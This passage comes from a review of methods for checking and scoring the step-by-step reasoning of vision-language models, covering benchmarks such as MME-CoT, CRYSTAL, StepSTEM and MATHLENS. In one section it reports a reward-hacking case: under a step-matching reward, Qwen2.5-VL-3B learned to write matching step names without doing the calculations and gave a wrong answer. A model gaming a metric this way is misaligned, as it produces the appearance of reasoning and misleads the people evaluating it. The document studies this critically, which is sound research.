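GPT-5.1 both wrote and approved the traces in DRT, which is an obvious weakness because a model that misreads a bar as 36 when writing may well misread it the same way when checking. Inference steps are less exposed to this problem because a checker can redo a subtraction from the stated numbers, and a program can do so without error. A perception step can be checked only against the image, so a checker that repeats the misreading will miss the error.

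Let *e* be the share of traces that contain a misreading, *m* the share of those that the checker fails to catch, and *f* the share of good traces that it wrongly rejects. Among the traces that it accepts, the share with a misreading is

*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose that *e* is 20% and *f* is 5%. If the checker misses 10% of the misreadings, only 2.6% of accepted traces contain one. If it misses 80%, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer, 17.4% do, which is little better than the original 20%. The result depends on how often the checker misses the errors that this particular writer makes, and a checker that scores well on other models' errors may still miss many of these.

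Experiments with related models suggest, but do not establish, that a verifier can share the blind spots of the model whose solutions it checks. In MM-Verify, Qwen2-VL-7B did worse when it judged its own solutions than when a vote ignored its judgment. In VisualPRM, InternVL2.5-8B reached 33.2% when it selected among eight of its own solutions, compared with 33.0% for a random choice, and InternVL2.5-78B raised this only to 34.2%. But Wang and colleagues found that these models approve most steps and give most solutions similar scores, so general leniency could explain the result without any shared blind spot.

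A better test is whether a verifier helps more when an unrelated model wrote the solutions. Sun and colleagues tested their verifier, which comes from Qwen2-VL-7B, on solutions by that model and by Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. These are its gains over a majority vote, in percentage points.

| Solutions per question | MathVista, Qwen2-VL | MathVista, Llama | MathVerse, Qwen2-VL | MathVerse, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
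| 4 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

On MathVista, the verifier helped Llama, the unrelated model, two to four times as much as it helped the related model, as one would expect if the verifier and the related model shared blind spots. But Llama also had lower scores there and more room to improve, and the pattern disappears on MathVerse. The figures also cover whole solutions, so they don't separate misreadings from faulty inferences. A direct test would have people mark both kinds of error in a set of traces, then measure how many of each a related and an unrelated checker catch.

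Agreement between checkers is reassuring only if they could disagree about the relevant facts. Xu and colleagues rescored the same responses with Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and the rewards from the latter two correlated with Qwen's at 0.94 to 0.95. But all three used the same reference traces, so a misreading that GPT-5.1 had written into a trace and approved would have affected all three sets of rewards. GPT-5.1 also judged the trained models' steps in a later analysis, using reference steps from the same pipeline. That analysis found that step rewards reduced unsupported claims, which is plausible but depends on how GPT-5.1 interpreted the images.

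The same reasoning applies to panels of frozen judges, in which several models vote on a trace without further training. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, a majority will miss 10.4% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three miss the same errors, the panel still misses 20% and uses three times the compute. *Reasoning Jury* used a panel of frozen judges to count defects, but on text problems, where the judges had no image to misread. For visual questions, the choice of judges probably matters more than their number.

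Steps can be checked more reliably against independent evidence about the image, which can come from people, the data table behind a chart, or the values used by a program to draw the image. Monte Carlo labels are also partly independent because they depend on the answer key rather than a model's opinion of the step. However, the continuations still come from a model that may repeat its usual errors in reading the image.

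### The methods compared

The costs below are in the units that each project reported or that follow from its procedure, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | Checker | Cost | What "verified" guarantees | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write each solution (VERIFY) | Three annotators | Three people's work on each of 600 puzzles | The annotators agree on a path to the answer | Gives one route and omits most perception |
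| People label a model's steps (VisualProcessBench) | Annotators with the answer key; researchers review about 10% | About $1,440 for 26,950 steps | A person judged each step | Fast work by people who know the answer |
| Monte Carlo labels (VisualPRM400K) | Answer key | 16 continuations per step, about 32 million in all | At least one continuation from the step reached the keyed answer | Passes lucky guesses and errors that cancel |
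| Filtered Monte Carlo labels (VRPRM, first stage) | Answer key and Kimi-K2.6 | The same continuations, plus calls to a second model | Steps labelled correct had at least 12 successes in 16, and Kimi-K2.6 agreed | Errors that cancel can still pass; no human audit |
| Self-verification (SVSR) | The model that wrote the trace | Longer responses | The model approved its own steps; training examples end in the right answer | Misses about 31% of its own errors |
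| Trained verifier (MM-Verify) | A 7-billion-parameter model trained on checks by GPT-4o and by itself | One verification per solution | The verifier judged the final answer to be correct | Training discards checks that reject a right answer with bad steps |
| Three checks on a teacher's traces (DRT) | GPT-5.1, which also wrote the traces | About $670 for the project's data | The answer is right and GPT-5.1 found no unsupported step | The writer and the checker can share a misreading |
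| Panel of frozen judges | Several models | One judgment per model and trace | Most of the judges approved | Little gain if the judges miss the same errors |

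## Scoring a model's steps against a reference solution

A grader with a reference trace can compute two scores. Step precision is the share of the model's steps that are correct or match the reference. Step recall is the share of the reference steps that appear in the model's trace. Most benchmarks combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by writing only one step it is likely to get right or by writing as many steps as possible.

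Suppose the reference for the three-bar chart has four steps: "The highest bar reaches 34", "The middle bar reaches 27", "The lowest bar reaches 22" and "34 minus 22 is 12". A model writes three: "The highest bar reaches 34. The middle bar reaches 30. The difference between the highest and the lowest is 12." Its first and last steps match the reference, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. The model's answer is still correct. It misread the middle bar, but the answer doesn't depend on that bar, and it may have read the lowest bar without mentioning it.

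A judge can also assess the steps without a reference. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *MME-CoT* that many visual questions are too hard for the judge, which then has no sound basis for grading a solution. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) adds that a small error can ruin a whole chain of reasoning, yet a judge with no correct solution for comparison can still give the chain a high score. With a reference, the result depends heavily on who wrote it and what counts as a match.

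### Key steps and the best-matching method

MME-CoT has 1,130 questions in six domains, including mathematics, logic and text in images. For the 837 questions that require reasoning, it lists key steps, which are the steps a solver must take to reach the correct answer. Of the 3,865 key steps, 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 are statements about the image. GPT-4o was given the correct answer to each question and drafted a solution. Annotators used the drafts to write the key steps, and worked out their own solution when a draft was unusable. If a question could be solved in several ways, they had to record them all.

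GPT-4o also grades the responses. To measure recall, it checks which key steps appear in a response, and the score uses the recorded method that the response matches best. To measure precision, it splits the response into steps and judges each perception and inference step. A step is correct if it matches a key step, is logically valid, or fits the annotators' description of the image. Correct steps that are missing from the reference therefore don't lower a model's precision.

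| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (115 questions only) | 92.0% | 49.3% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| Virgo-72B | 79.5% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3% | 44.2% | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.6% | 32.0% | 42.1% | 26.0% |

The best models got most of their steps right but covered only about half of the key steps. Wrong answers explain some of that shortfall, because the final answer is itself a key step and a solution that goes wrong halfway will usually miss the correct conclusions after that point. These models answered about 60% of the questions incorrectly, which necessarily lowered their recall. Consistent with this, GPT-4o covered 64.3% of the key statements about the image but only 49.9% of the key conclusions.

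Jiang and colleagues also report that models with long traces sometimes reach correct answers while skipping intermediate steps. They cite QVQ and Virgo, which answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall. The gaps are small. Compared with GPT-4o, QVQ was 0.4 points higher in accuracy and 0.7 points lower in recall, while Virgo was 1.2 points higher in accuracy and 2.0 points lower in recall. The accuracy gaps amount to about three and ten questions out of 837, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The averages also don't show whether the models skipped steps on the questions they got right. Measuring recall on only those questions would test the claim directly.

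GPT-4o drafted the reference solutions and graded the responses, and was also one of the models evaluated. It had the highest recall, which may be partly because its phrasing resembles that of the reference solutions.

A model has to write out its steps before they can be scored, and writing them can change its answers. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect on the 293 questions that mainly test perception by asking models either for step-by-step reasoning or for the answer alone. The step-by-step prompt lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy from 75.4% to 68.9% and InternVL2.5-8B's from 64.2% to 57.3%, while GPT-4o lost only one point. The comparison is unreliable for QVQ, Virgo and Kimi k1.5 because they often reasoned at length even when asked not to.

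In long traces, the model also goes back over its work. GPT-4o counted such a reflection as valid if it correctly pointed out a mistake or confirmed a conclusion with a new insight. 61.7% of QVQ's reflections and 72.2% of Kimi k1.5's were valid. In 200 of QVQ's responses, the most common failure was reflecting on a wrong conclusion and reaching another wrong one.

VRC-Bench, introduced in *LlamaV-o1*, uses GPT-4o in a similar way. It has over 1,000 items with 4,173 reasoning steps, which GPT-4o drafted and people checked. The checkers corrected more than 25% of the data. GPT-4o compares each response with the reference on ten attributes, such as redundancy, invented content and missing steps, and averages the ratings instead of counting matches.

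GPT-4o received the highest step score on VRC-Bench, 76.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.1 for its steps but gave more correct answers (61.2% against 59.3%). GPT-4o mini had almost the same step score as Gemini 2.0 Flash, with only 56.4% correct answers. The judge may have favoured solutions in the style of its own model family, or the two OpenAI models may have given better explanations.

### References assembled from four models

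A much larger benchmark, CRYSTAL, replaces the human-edited draft with a combination of several models' drafts. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) took its 6,372 items from five existing datasets. Nearly half come from MathVision, a collection of competition mathematics, and about a third from ScienceQA. The reference solutions average 11.6 steps and range from 3 to 42.

Four open models from different families receive the question, the image and the correct answer, and each lists the steps that justify the answer. Together they usually propose 20 to 60 steps, many of them paraphrases of each other. To merge the paraphrases, a program uses a sentence encoder to turn each step into a vector, which should be similar for steps with similar meanings. It then links steps whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45, where 1 means they point the same way. From each linked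 group, it keeps the step that is closest on average to the rest. In an illustration with a stricter threshold, this reduced 48 proposed steps to eight.

A fifth model, Molmo-72B, then checks that the steps are consistent, skip nothing, fit the image and lead to the answer. A trained annotator checks the same four things. An item that fails either check goes back for new proposals, and Barrios and Jin say that fewer than 5% of items did.

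Merging removes duplicates, but the procedure as described has no minimum number of votes, so a step that only one model proposed can stay in the reference. This probably helps explain why the references are so long. If the models disagree about a value, the program may put "the bar reaches 36" and "the bar reaches 34" in the same group and keep whichever is more central, even if it is wrong. Molmo-72B or the annotator would then have to notice the error.

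The published examples suggest that these checks were not very strict. In one chart item, a reference step confirms that the total "matches the expected answer value", which requires already knowing the answer. For a question about waxing a snowboard, the listed answer is option B, but the reference steps support option A. The printed example may have swapped the options, but if it didn't, both checks missed the contradiction.

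### What CRYSTAL measures and what it found

CRYSTAL scores a response by comparing its steps with the reference steps using another sentence encoder. It pairs steps one to one, with a minimum similarity of 0.35. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of steps the model wrote, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of reference steps. Match F1 is the average F1 over all items. Unlike MME-CoT, CRYSTAL gives no credit for a true step that is missing from the reference.

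One question is which of three game consoles is the smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle one but had just written that it was larger than the others. Answer-only scoring gives this response full credit, while its Match F1 is 0.15.

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models. The last column of the table shows the average number of steps each model wrote, divided by 11.6, the average number of steps in a reference solution.

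| Model | Accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99% | 0.612 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.66% | 0.659 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.59% | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.95% | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.22% | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.35% | 0.564 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.40 |
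| Gemma3-4B | 28.65% | 0.618 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.66% | 0.512 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.34 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but six models had a higher Match F1. GPT-5-mini had by far the highest Match F1 and slightly lower accuracy than GPT-5. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 32B model matched the references better than the 8B model but answered fewer questions correctly. Precision exceeded recall for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking, because the models output a few safe steps and leave out the rest.

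The table also gives reason to doubt the metric. Gemma3-4B answered half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored slightly higher on Match F1. LLaVA-v1.6-7B got three quarters of the answers wrong, yet its precision was higher than GPT-5's. Either these weaker models reason almost flawlessly until the final answer, or the metric is counting false steps as matches to the reference solutions.

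### False matches

Barrios and Jin had a human annotator judge 100 pairs of steps, each with one step from a model and one from a reference solution. The annotator did not see the program's verdicts. The program accepted 53 pairs as matches, and the annotator confirmed 37 of these. About 30% of the accepted matches were therefore false. The annotator agreed with all 47 rejections, so all of the program's mistakes favoured the model.

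The sample deliberately included many hard cases near the threshold, so the share of false matches in ordinary scoring may be lower. But errors also occurred well above the threshold, where the annotator confirmed only 16 of the 25 pairs with a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70. If 30% of GPT-5's matches were false, its precision would be about 0.65 instead of 0.925.

Barrios and Jin find the results reassuring because overall agreement was 84%, no clearly unrelated steps were matched, and the disagreements were over pairs whose equivalence is ambiguous. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.534, but their counts give about 0.68, which would support their case better. However, overall agreement includes many easy rejections, while precision and recall both depend on the accepted pairs.

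They also scored five models using four encoders, with five thresholds for each encoder, and the ranking of the models never changed. They argue that unreliable matching would have produced contradictory rankings across encoders. The result shows that the ranking doesn't come from the peculiarities of one encoder, but all four could still share a weakness. The encoder they chose gave the models the highest scores, but it may not be the one that agrees best with people.

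Numbers are a likely shared weakness. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used models that turn text into vectors and found that they generally struggle to capture numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. For the three-bar chart, "The highest bar reaches 36" differs from the correct step by a single digit and may well pass a threshold of 0.35. If it does, all three steps in the trace that misreads the bars as 36 and 24 would count as matches, giving a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

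This seems to have happened in a published example. Gemma3-12B had to count the years in which a country's savings were above average. It put the average at 9.5% when it was about 6.3%, read one year's value as 13.5% when it was about 5.6%, and gave the wrong answer. Its Match F1 was 0.857, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75. Barrios and Jin attribute the lower precision to the two wrong numbers. But the model wrote eight steps and the reference has six, so with one-to-one matching, precision could not exceed 0.75, and eight correct steps would have earned the same score.

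In a geometry example, MiniCPM-v2.6-8B's output classified a triangle as equilateral because two of its sides were equal, and then gave an irrelevant remark about regular hexagons as justification for the answer. All three of its steps matched the reference, for a precision of 1. The F1 was low, at 0.214, only because the reference had 25 steps, which reduced recall.

### Short traces and long references

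With one-to-one matching, a model that writes five steps can match at most five reference steps. GPT-5 wrote 5.29 steps on average, or 46% of the average reference length, and its recall was 0.479. Recall for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 Instant was also within about two percentage points of their length relative to the reference. Recall can slightly exceed relative length because it is averaged over items. The recall of these three models therefore mostly reflects how many steps they wrote.

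The instructions encouraged this difference. A prompt for the models that wrote the references gave 15 to 20 items as typical, while the prompt for the tested models asked for enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". The tested models were also instructed to analyse the image silently and not to reveal their internal reasoning, so the listed steps may omit some of a model's reasoning.

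Barrios and Jin reply that the omissions are real and the references are not too detailed, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of 0.765. But Gemini took 17.1 steps per question to reach that recall. This shows that a model can write most of the reference steps, but not that a good solution needs them. Barrios and Jin also point out that none of the commercial models helped to write the references, so low recall is not limited to models related to those that did. This addresses the concern about favouritism, but not the one about length.

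One of the paper's own examples of cherry-picking shows how a short solution can score poorly even when every step matches the reference. Qwen3-VL-32B had to compare the shaded areas of three equal squares. It calculated each area as a quarter of the square and correctly concluded that all three were equal. All six of its steps matched, but the reference had 31, including identifying midpoints and proving triangles congruent, so recall was 0.194 and F1 was 0.324. A teacher might want more justification, but would be unlikely to consider the solution only one-third complete.

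A fairer measure of omissions would count only steps necessary to a solution. MME-CoT aims for this with its key steps, which average fewer than five per question. One could also give the tested models the same length guidance that the reference writers received and see how much of the gap remains.

### Penalties for the order of steps

A list of correct steps in a jumbled order is not a good explanation, so CRYSTAL has a second score that takes order into account. The program looks at the matched steps and finds the largest set that appears in the same relative order in both traces. It divides the size of this set by the number of matches and calls the result the LIS ratio, after "longest increasing subsequence". Then

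Ordered Match F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × LIS ratio).

Suppose the reference solution for the three-bar chart has three steps: read the highest bar, read the lowest bar, and subtract. A model that reads the lowest bar first has only two of its three steps in the reference order. Its LIS ratio is 2/3, and its score falls from 1 to 0.9, although its solution is just as good. Perception steps often have no natural order, but a subtraction has to come after the readings it uses. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their measure does not yet represent which steps depend on which.

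They report that even the models with the best Match F1 kept fewer than 60% of their matched steps in the right order. GPT-5-mini had an LIS ratio of 0.560, with about seven matched steps per question. Seven steps in random order have an average ratio of about 0.50. It is more plausible that many reference steps could come in any order, or that the program pairs steps with the wrong counterparts, than that a model with 55.59% accuracy writes its steps in nearly random order.

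The LIS ratio also favours short answers. MiniCPM-v2.6-8B had the highest ratio of the 20 models, 0.854, because it averaged only 1.31 steps per question and a single step is always in order. Multiplying the ratio by Match F1 corrects for this, since a model with few matches has a low Match F1.

### Training on the step scores

Barrios and Jin also used step matching as a reward in training. They started with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and compared several rewards. One depended only on the format and the final answer. Another added a separate term for matching steps. Their own proposal, the Causal Process Reward, makes the value of the steps depend on whether the answer is right:

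- if the answer is correct, reward = 0.65 + 0.35 × F1;
- if the answer is wrong, reward = 0.3 × 0.35 × F1.

A correct answer gets a reward of 0.65 with no matching steps and 1 with perfect steps, while a wrong answer with perfect steps gets only 0.105. The reward is called multiplicative because the step score is multiplied by a smaller factor when the answer is wrong. A lucky guess still gets far more than a good attempt that fails at the end, but matching steps raise the reward for a correct answer. In the curriculum version, the model first trains on answers alone, then on the new reward, starting with items that have few reference steps and moving to those with many.

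| Reward | Accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.85% | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
| Answer only | 44.30% | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Separate terms for answer and steps | 44.92% | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.40% | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Causal Process Reward with curriculum | 47.52% | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |

Training on answers raised accuracy by about 4.5 points but lowered Match F1. An answer-only benchmark would have shown only the improvement. The fall in precision is more informative than the fall in recall, because writing less can lower recall but does not by itself lower precision. With the curriculum, the new reward raised both accuracy and Match F1. The same method raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy from 37.61% to 45.76% and its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833.

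The rewards are harder to compare than the table suggests. The runs with the answer-only reward and the separate terms broke down numerically after 1,500 training steps, so their figures come from earlier checkpoints, while the curriculum run lasted 4,200 steps. Without the curriculum, the new reward produced lower accuracy than the answer-only reward. The gain in accuracy may therefore come largely from the order and length of training.

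Raising Match F1 is also easier than improving reasoning. During training, the program measured similarity by the words two steps had in common, which takes less compute than an encoder but is no better at checking numbers. The training references had not gone through Molmo-72B or an annotator. InternVL3.5-4B's precision hardly changed, but its recall more than doubled because it went from 3.75 steps per question to 9.49.

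Barrios and Jin show a case where this went wrong. A question gives a circle of radius 5 inside a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide, and asks for the rectangle's area. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B worked out a width of 10 and a length of 20 and correctly answered 200. After training, it wrote steps such as "Identify the radius of the circle" and "Calculate the length of the rectangle", gave no values and answered 100. All six steps matched the reference, even though the model had learned to name the steps of a solution without carrying them out.

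### Several solutions and drawn steps

Scoring against a single reference solution penalises a model that solves the problem another way. StepSTEM, the benchmark introduced in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), therefore includes alternative solutions for some of its 283 graduate-level problems, which are mostly in engineering and physics. Seventy-two problems have a second solution, and 14 of those also have a third. Experts kept an alternative only if it was correct and took a substantially different route. The scoring program compares a model's trace with every available solution and keeps the best score.

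In one problem, the task is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference solution adds up the contributions of the masses, and the other uses an inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. Both reached the correct answer, with similar best-match scores of 0.65 and 0.70. For problems like this, the same trace can score very differently depending on the reference. This is a reason to use multiple references, but three quarters of StepSTEM's problems have only one.

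StepSTEM also includes visual steps, such as an intermediate diagram. Its reference solutions average 4.0 text steps and 3.3 visual steps. Experts marked the relevant region of each reference image, and the program searches for similar regions in the images the model draws.

Each solution gets a local and a global score. The local score is based on aligning the model's text steps with the reference in order. The alignment can skip steps but not reverse them. For the global score, a judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, determines what share of the key points appears anywhere in the trace, which is fairer than the local score to solutions with a different order or level of detail. The combined score is the root mean square of the two, √((local² + global²)/2).

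| Model | Correct text answers | Combined step score | Key points covered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | 38.1 | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | 37.9 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with GPT-Image | 33.2% | 71.5 | 74.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 0.4% | 41.0 | 38.7% |

The combined scores are misleading for models that only write text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cannot draw, so they automatically score zero on every visual step. Janus-Pro, which can draw, received a higher combined score than either, even though it answered only one of the 269 text-answer problems correctly. The share of key points covered in text is a better basis for comparing these models. On that measure, the two text-only models are about level with GPT-5.4.

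The step scores are somewhat related to whether the final answer is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's text covered 87.3% of the key points when its answer was correct and 61.7% when it was wrong. GPT-5.4's figures were 87.2% and 68.8%. Part of this difference could arise because a failed solution misses the last key points, as in MME-CoT.

To check the automatic scores, three experts assessed four models' solutions to 20 problems. They counted how many reference steps each solution completed in order before its first failure. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* presents the results as curves that rise and fall with the automatic scores, but gives no agreement coefficient. The experts also used the same references and required the same order, so the check provides little evidence about whether the references cover all the good solutions.

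### Reasoning as a tree

*RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) represents a solution as a tree, which shows which steps depend on each other, as a list does not. The leaves are pieces of evidence from the image or the text, and each inference is a node above the evidence and conclusions it uses. On the three-bar chart, the two readings would sit side by side below the subtraction, so reading the lowest bar first would make no difference.

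The RPTS-Eval benchmark has 390 items, each with a statement that the model has to accept or reject by combining visual and textual clues. For example, water inside a box can show whether it was open in the rain. GPT-4 rewrites each model's reasoning as a series of premises and conclusions, and each step receives a score from 0 to 1. If the conclusion comes directly from the image, the score is its similarity to the correct statement. For other steps, GPT-4 judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A step that fails is judged again with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as premises, at a 20% penalty.

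The overall score, called RPTS, is a weighted average of the step scores *s*:

RPTS = Σ *w*·*s* / Σ *w*, where *w* = λ^|*h*_f − *h*|.

Here *h* is the height of a step in the tree, *h*_f is the height the evaluator wants to emphasise, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from *h*_f. Wang and Zang use λ = 0.9 and *h*_f = 1, which gives the most weight to the first conclusions drawn from the evidence. The two bar readings then each have a weight of 1 and the subtraction has a weight of 0.9, so if both readings score 0 and the subtraction scores 1, the result is 0.9/2.9, or 0.31.

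Because the score averages only the steps that the model wrote, it does not penalize a solution for being short. An omission lowers the score only if it leaves a later conclusion without support. The method scores both correct and incorrect answers, so it can filter out correct answers with poor reasoning. Wang and Zang recalculated accuracy after removing correct answers with an RPTS below 0.5. The table shows the results for the English version.

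| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Share of correct answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 84% | about 2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 79% | 66% | about 16% |
| InternVL2-76B | 73% | 70% | about 5% |
| Llava-Next-7B | 62% | 32% | about 48% |

Llama-3.2-90B was six points ahead of InternVL2-76B on answers alone but four points behind once the reasoning counted. Guessing would get 50% of these items right, so it's no surprise that a weak model such as Llava-Next-7B had many correct answers with little sound reasoning to support them.

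The percentage of low-scoring correct answers depends on how the steps are weighted. For InternVL2-26B, it was 10.3% when all steps had equal weight and 18.2% when the first conclusions had most of the weight. GPT-4's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on 200 reasoning samples, the smallest error among the five judges tested. An error of that size could still put a trace that scores near 0.5 on the wrong side of the threshold.

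The removal could also miss misread values. The score for a conclusion drawn from the image depends on textual similarity, so "The highest bar reaches 36" might also get nearly full marks here. If both misreadings scored 0.9, the trace with 36 and 24 would have an RPTS of 0.93 and easily avoid removal.

Wang and Zang also compared conclusions drawn from visual and textual clues. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 on visual conclusions and 0.88 on textual ones, while InternVL2-76B averaged 0.60 and 0.92. They conclude that open models in particular struggle to extract the information they need from images. But they scored the visual conclusions with a similarity measure and the textual ones with GPT-4, so part of the gap may come from the different scoring methods.

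## Controlled tests of reading the image and drawing inferences

Many of these scoring problems disappear when an image is generated from a known description. If a program draws the three-bar chart from the values 34, 27 and 22, the same program can compute the answer to any question about the chart, including the height of each bar. A sentence that gives a height of 36 can then be marked wrong, however closely it resembles the reference.

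A known description also lets researchers present one problem in several ways. They can show the chart and ask only for the heights, which tests perception. They can give the heights in words and ask for the difference, which tests inference. Or they can show the chart and ask for the difference, as an ordinary benchmark does. Comparing the three results helps them locate a failure without reading the trace.

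### Programs behind the questions

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is an early benchmark of this kind. Its 100,000 images show cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A program chooses the objects and their positions, then renders the picture. Each of the roughly one million questions has a small program that computes the answer from the list of objects. For "How many red things are there?", the question's program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them, so the result of every step is available.

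Johnson and colleagues used these programs to show that a model can answer correctly without solving every step. In one example, a scene contains a cylinder and two brown cubes, and the question asks for the colour of the cube behind the cylinder. A model can ignore the cylinder, report the colour of either cube, and still be right. The researchers looked for the shortest version of each program that still gave the same answer and called this the effective question. On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy fell as the effective question got longer but did not depend on the length of the full program.

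The models of 2016 also had trouble combining facts. The best could often identify an object's colour or size, but when asked whether two objects had the same colour or size, all the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the method to photographs. People had listed the objects, attributes and relations in about 113,000 images, and software generated more than 22 million questions from these lists. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" finds the white table, then the apple on it, then the apple's colour. The lists are less reliable than CLEVR's because people wrote them, and Hudson and Manning had to remove inaccurate entries.

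The programs also show which answers imply others. A model that has called an apple red should not later call it green. Hudson and Manning measured how often a model that answered a question correctly also got the implied questions right. People did so 98.4% of the time and the best model 81.6%. A model that never saw the images still reached 68.7%, so a fairly high consistency score does not require perception.

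### Geometry problems with every fact written down

Geometry makes this possible with harder problems. *FormalGeo* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal language for plane geometry with 88 predicates, such as one for points that lie on a line, and 196 theorems. Its dataset, FormalGeo-7K, describes 6,981 problems in this language and gives a sequence of theorems that solves each one. According to *FGeo-TP* (2024), the problems come from online sources and existing collections, including Geometry3K and GeoQA.

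*FGeo-DRL* (2024) reports that sixteen graduate students spent 13 weeks on the annotation. A solver program checked that their theorem sequences were consistent with the problem descriptions. The solver can confirm that a conclusion follows from the listed facts, but not that a student copied the facts correctly from the diagram.

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, turned 926 of these problems into the MATHLENS benchmark. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is much the same as a vision-language model.) From each formal description, they generated a full description in words, a new diagram, a main question, and about seven perception questions on average. The main question leaves out every fact that the diagram supplies, so nobody can solve it from the question alone. MathVerse also moves information between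 text and diagram, but Chung and colleagues found that some of its text versions omit relations that appear only in the diagram.

To draw a diagram, a program converts each fact into an equation. If AB is perpendicular to BC, for example, the coordinates must satisfy

(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)(*x*<sub>C</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>) + (*y*<sub>A</sub> − *y*<sub>B</sub>)(*y*<sub>C</sub> − *y*<sub>B</sub>) = 0.

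A numerical solver then looks for positions that satisfy all the equations. Each problem has eight versions of its diagram: the original, the redrawn one and six modified ones. These add random lines or shapes, flip or rotate the figure, rename the points, or place a second diagram beside the first.

Two of the researchers screened the candidate problems and kept 56%. They agreed on 95.8% of their decisions. Most of the rejected problems had invalid or unclear diagrams. The two researchers also discarded every problem they failed to solve, so MATHLENS cannot provide a human error rate for comparison.

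### Three tests and what they leave over

In one problem, the diagram labels angle DFB as 65°. The first test is a perception question about this label, with two options. In the second, the model has to solve the problem without the diagram, using a text version that includes "∠DFB = 65°" and all the other facts. The third test gives the diagram and the main question. Chung and colleagues sort wrong answers on the third test by the results of the other two.

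| Perception questions | Text version | Category of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | Perception and reasoning |
| Failed | Solved | Perception |
| Passed | Failed | Reasoning |
| Passed | Solved | Multimodal-specific |

The last category contains the remaining failures, in which the model could read the facts when asked and could solve the problem when given them, but failed when it had to do both. Chung and colleagues compare this to the "compositionality gap" in language models, where a model can answer every part of a question correctly and still get the whole wrong.

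A missing perception question cannot explain these failures, because each listed fact has its own question and the solver has verified that these facts are enough to derive the answer. However, lucky guesses can explain some of them. A model that reads six facts and guesses the seventh has a 50% chance of getting all seven questions right. If it then solves the problem incorrectly because it never read the seventh fact, the error still counts as multimodal-specific. The researchers also tried perception questions with four options, which make lucky guesses less likely. Their main conclusions did not change, but weaker models became more biased towards particular options.

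The residual can also include perceptual problems that the formal facts do not describe, such as difficulty finding the right line in a crowded figure. A model that is sensitive to small details of the prompt might also solve the text version and fail the diagram version only because the prompts differ. The category therefore shows that the two measured skills were not enough, but it does not identify the cause of the failures.

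### What different kinds of training changed

Chung and colleagues used MATHLENS to compare released models, many of which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Developers had trained the models by imitation (learning to reproduce written solutions), by reinforcement learning, or by one after the other. Some written solutions were for problems with images, and others for text-only problems. The last column gives the chance that a model's answers to two versions of the same diagram agree, whether or not they are right.

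| Model | Training | Text version solved | Redrawn diagram solved | Agreement across diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Starting point | 38.9% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
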